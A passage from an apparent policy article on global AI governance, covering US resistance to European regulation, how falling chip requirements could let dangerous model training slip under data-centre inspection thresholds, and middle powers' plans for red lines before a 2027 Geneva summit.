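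He also argues that outside pressure weakens over time. Foreign rules work best when officials negotiate them quietly, before politicians notice, but AI is now among the most prominent political issues in the world. He expects even a Democratic administration to resist European regulation. EU leaders are more hopeful. Since the Democrats won November's congressional elections, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has described cooperation with Congress as an opening for talks on global rules, though a slow one, according to Uuk.

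Technical progress may also reduce governments' power. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 advanced chips today, and better methods cut the number needed by two-thirds each year. It would take about 11,000 chips in two years and 3,700 in three. If inspectors monitored only data centres with at least 10,000 chips, they would miss such a project in the third year. They could lower the limit, but they would have many more buildings to inspect and owners to persuade. The states that make the chips would also have less leverage over anyone who had already bought a few thousand.

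Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the rules may be harder to enforce. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to agree on common red lines for the Geneva AI summit in June 2027, which leaves these countries about half a year to write them.
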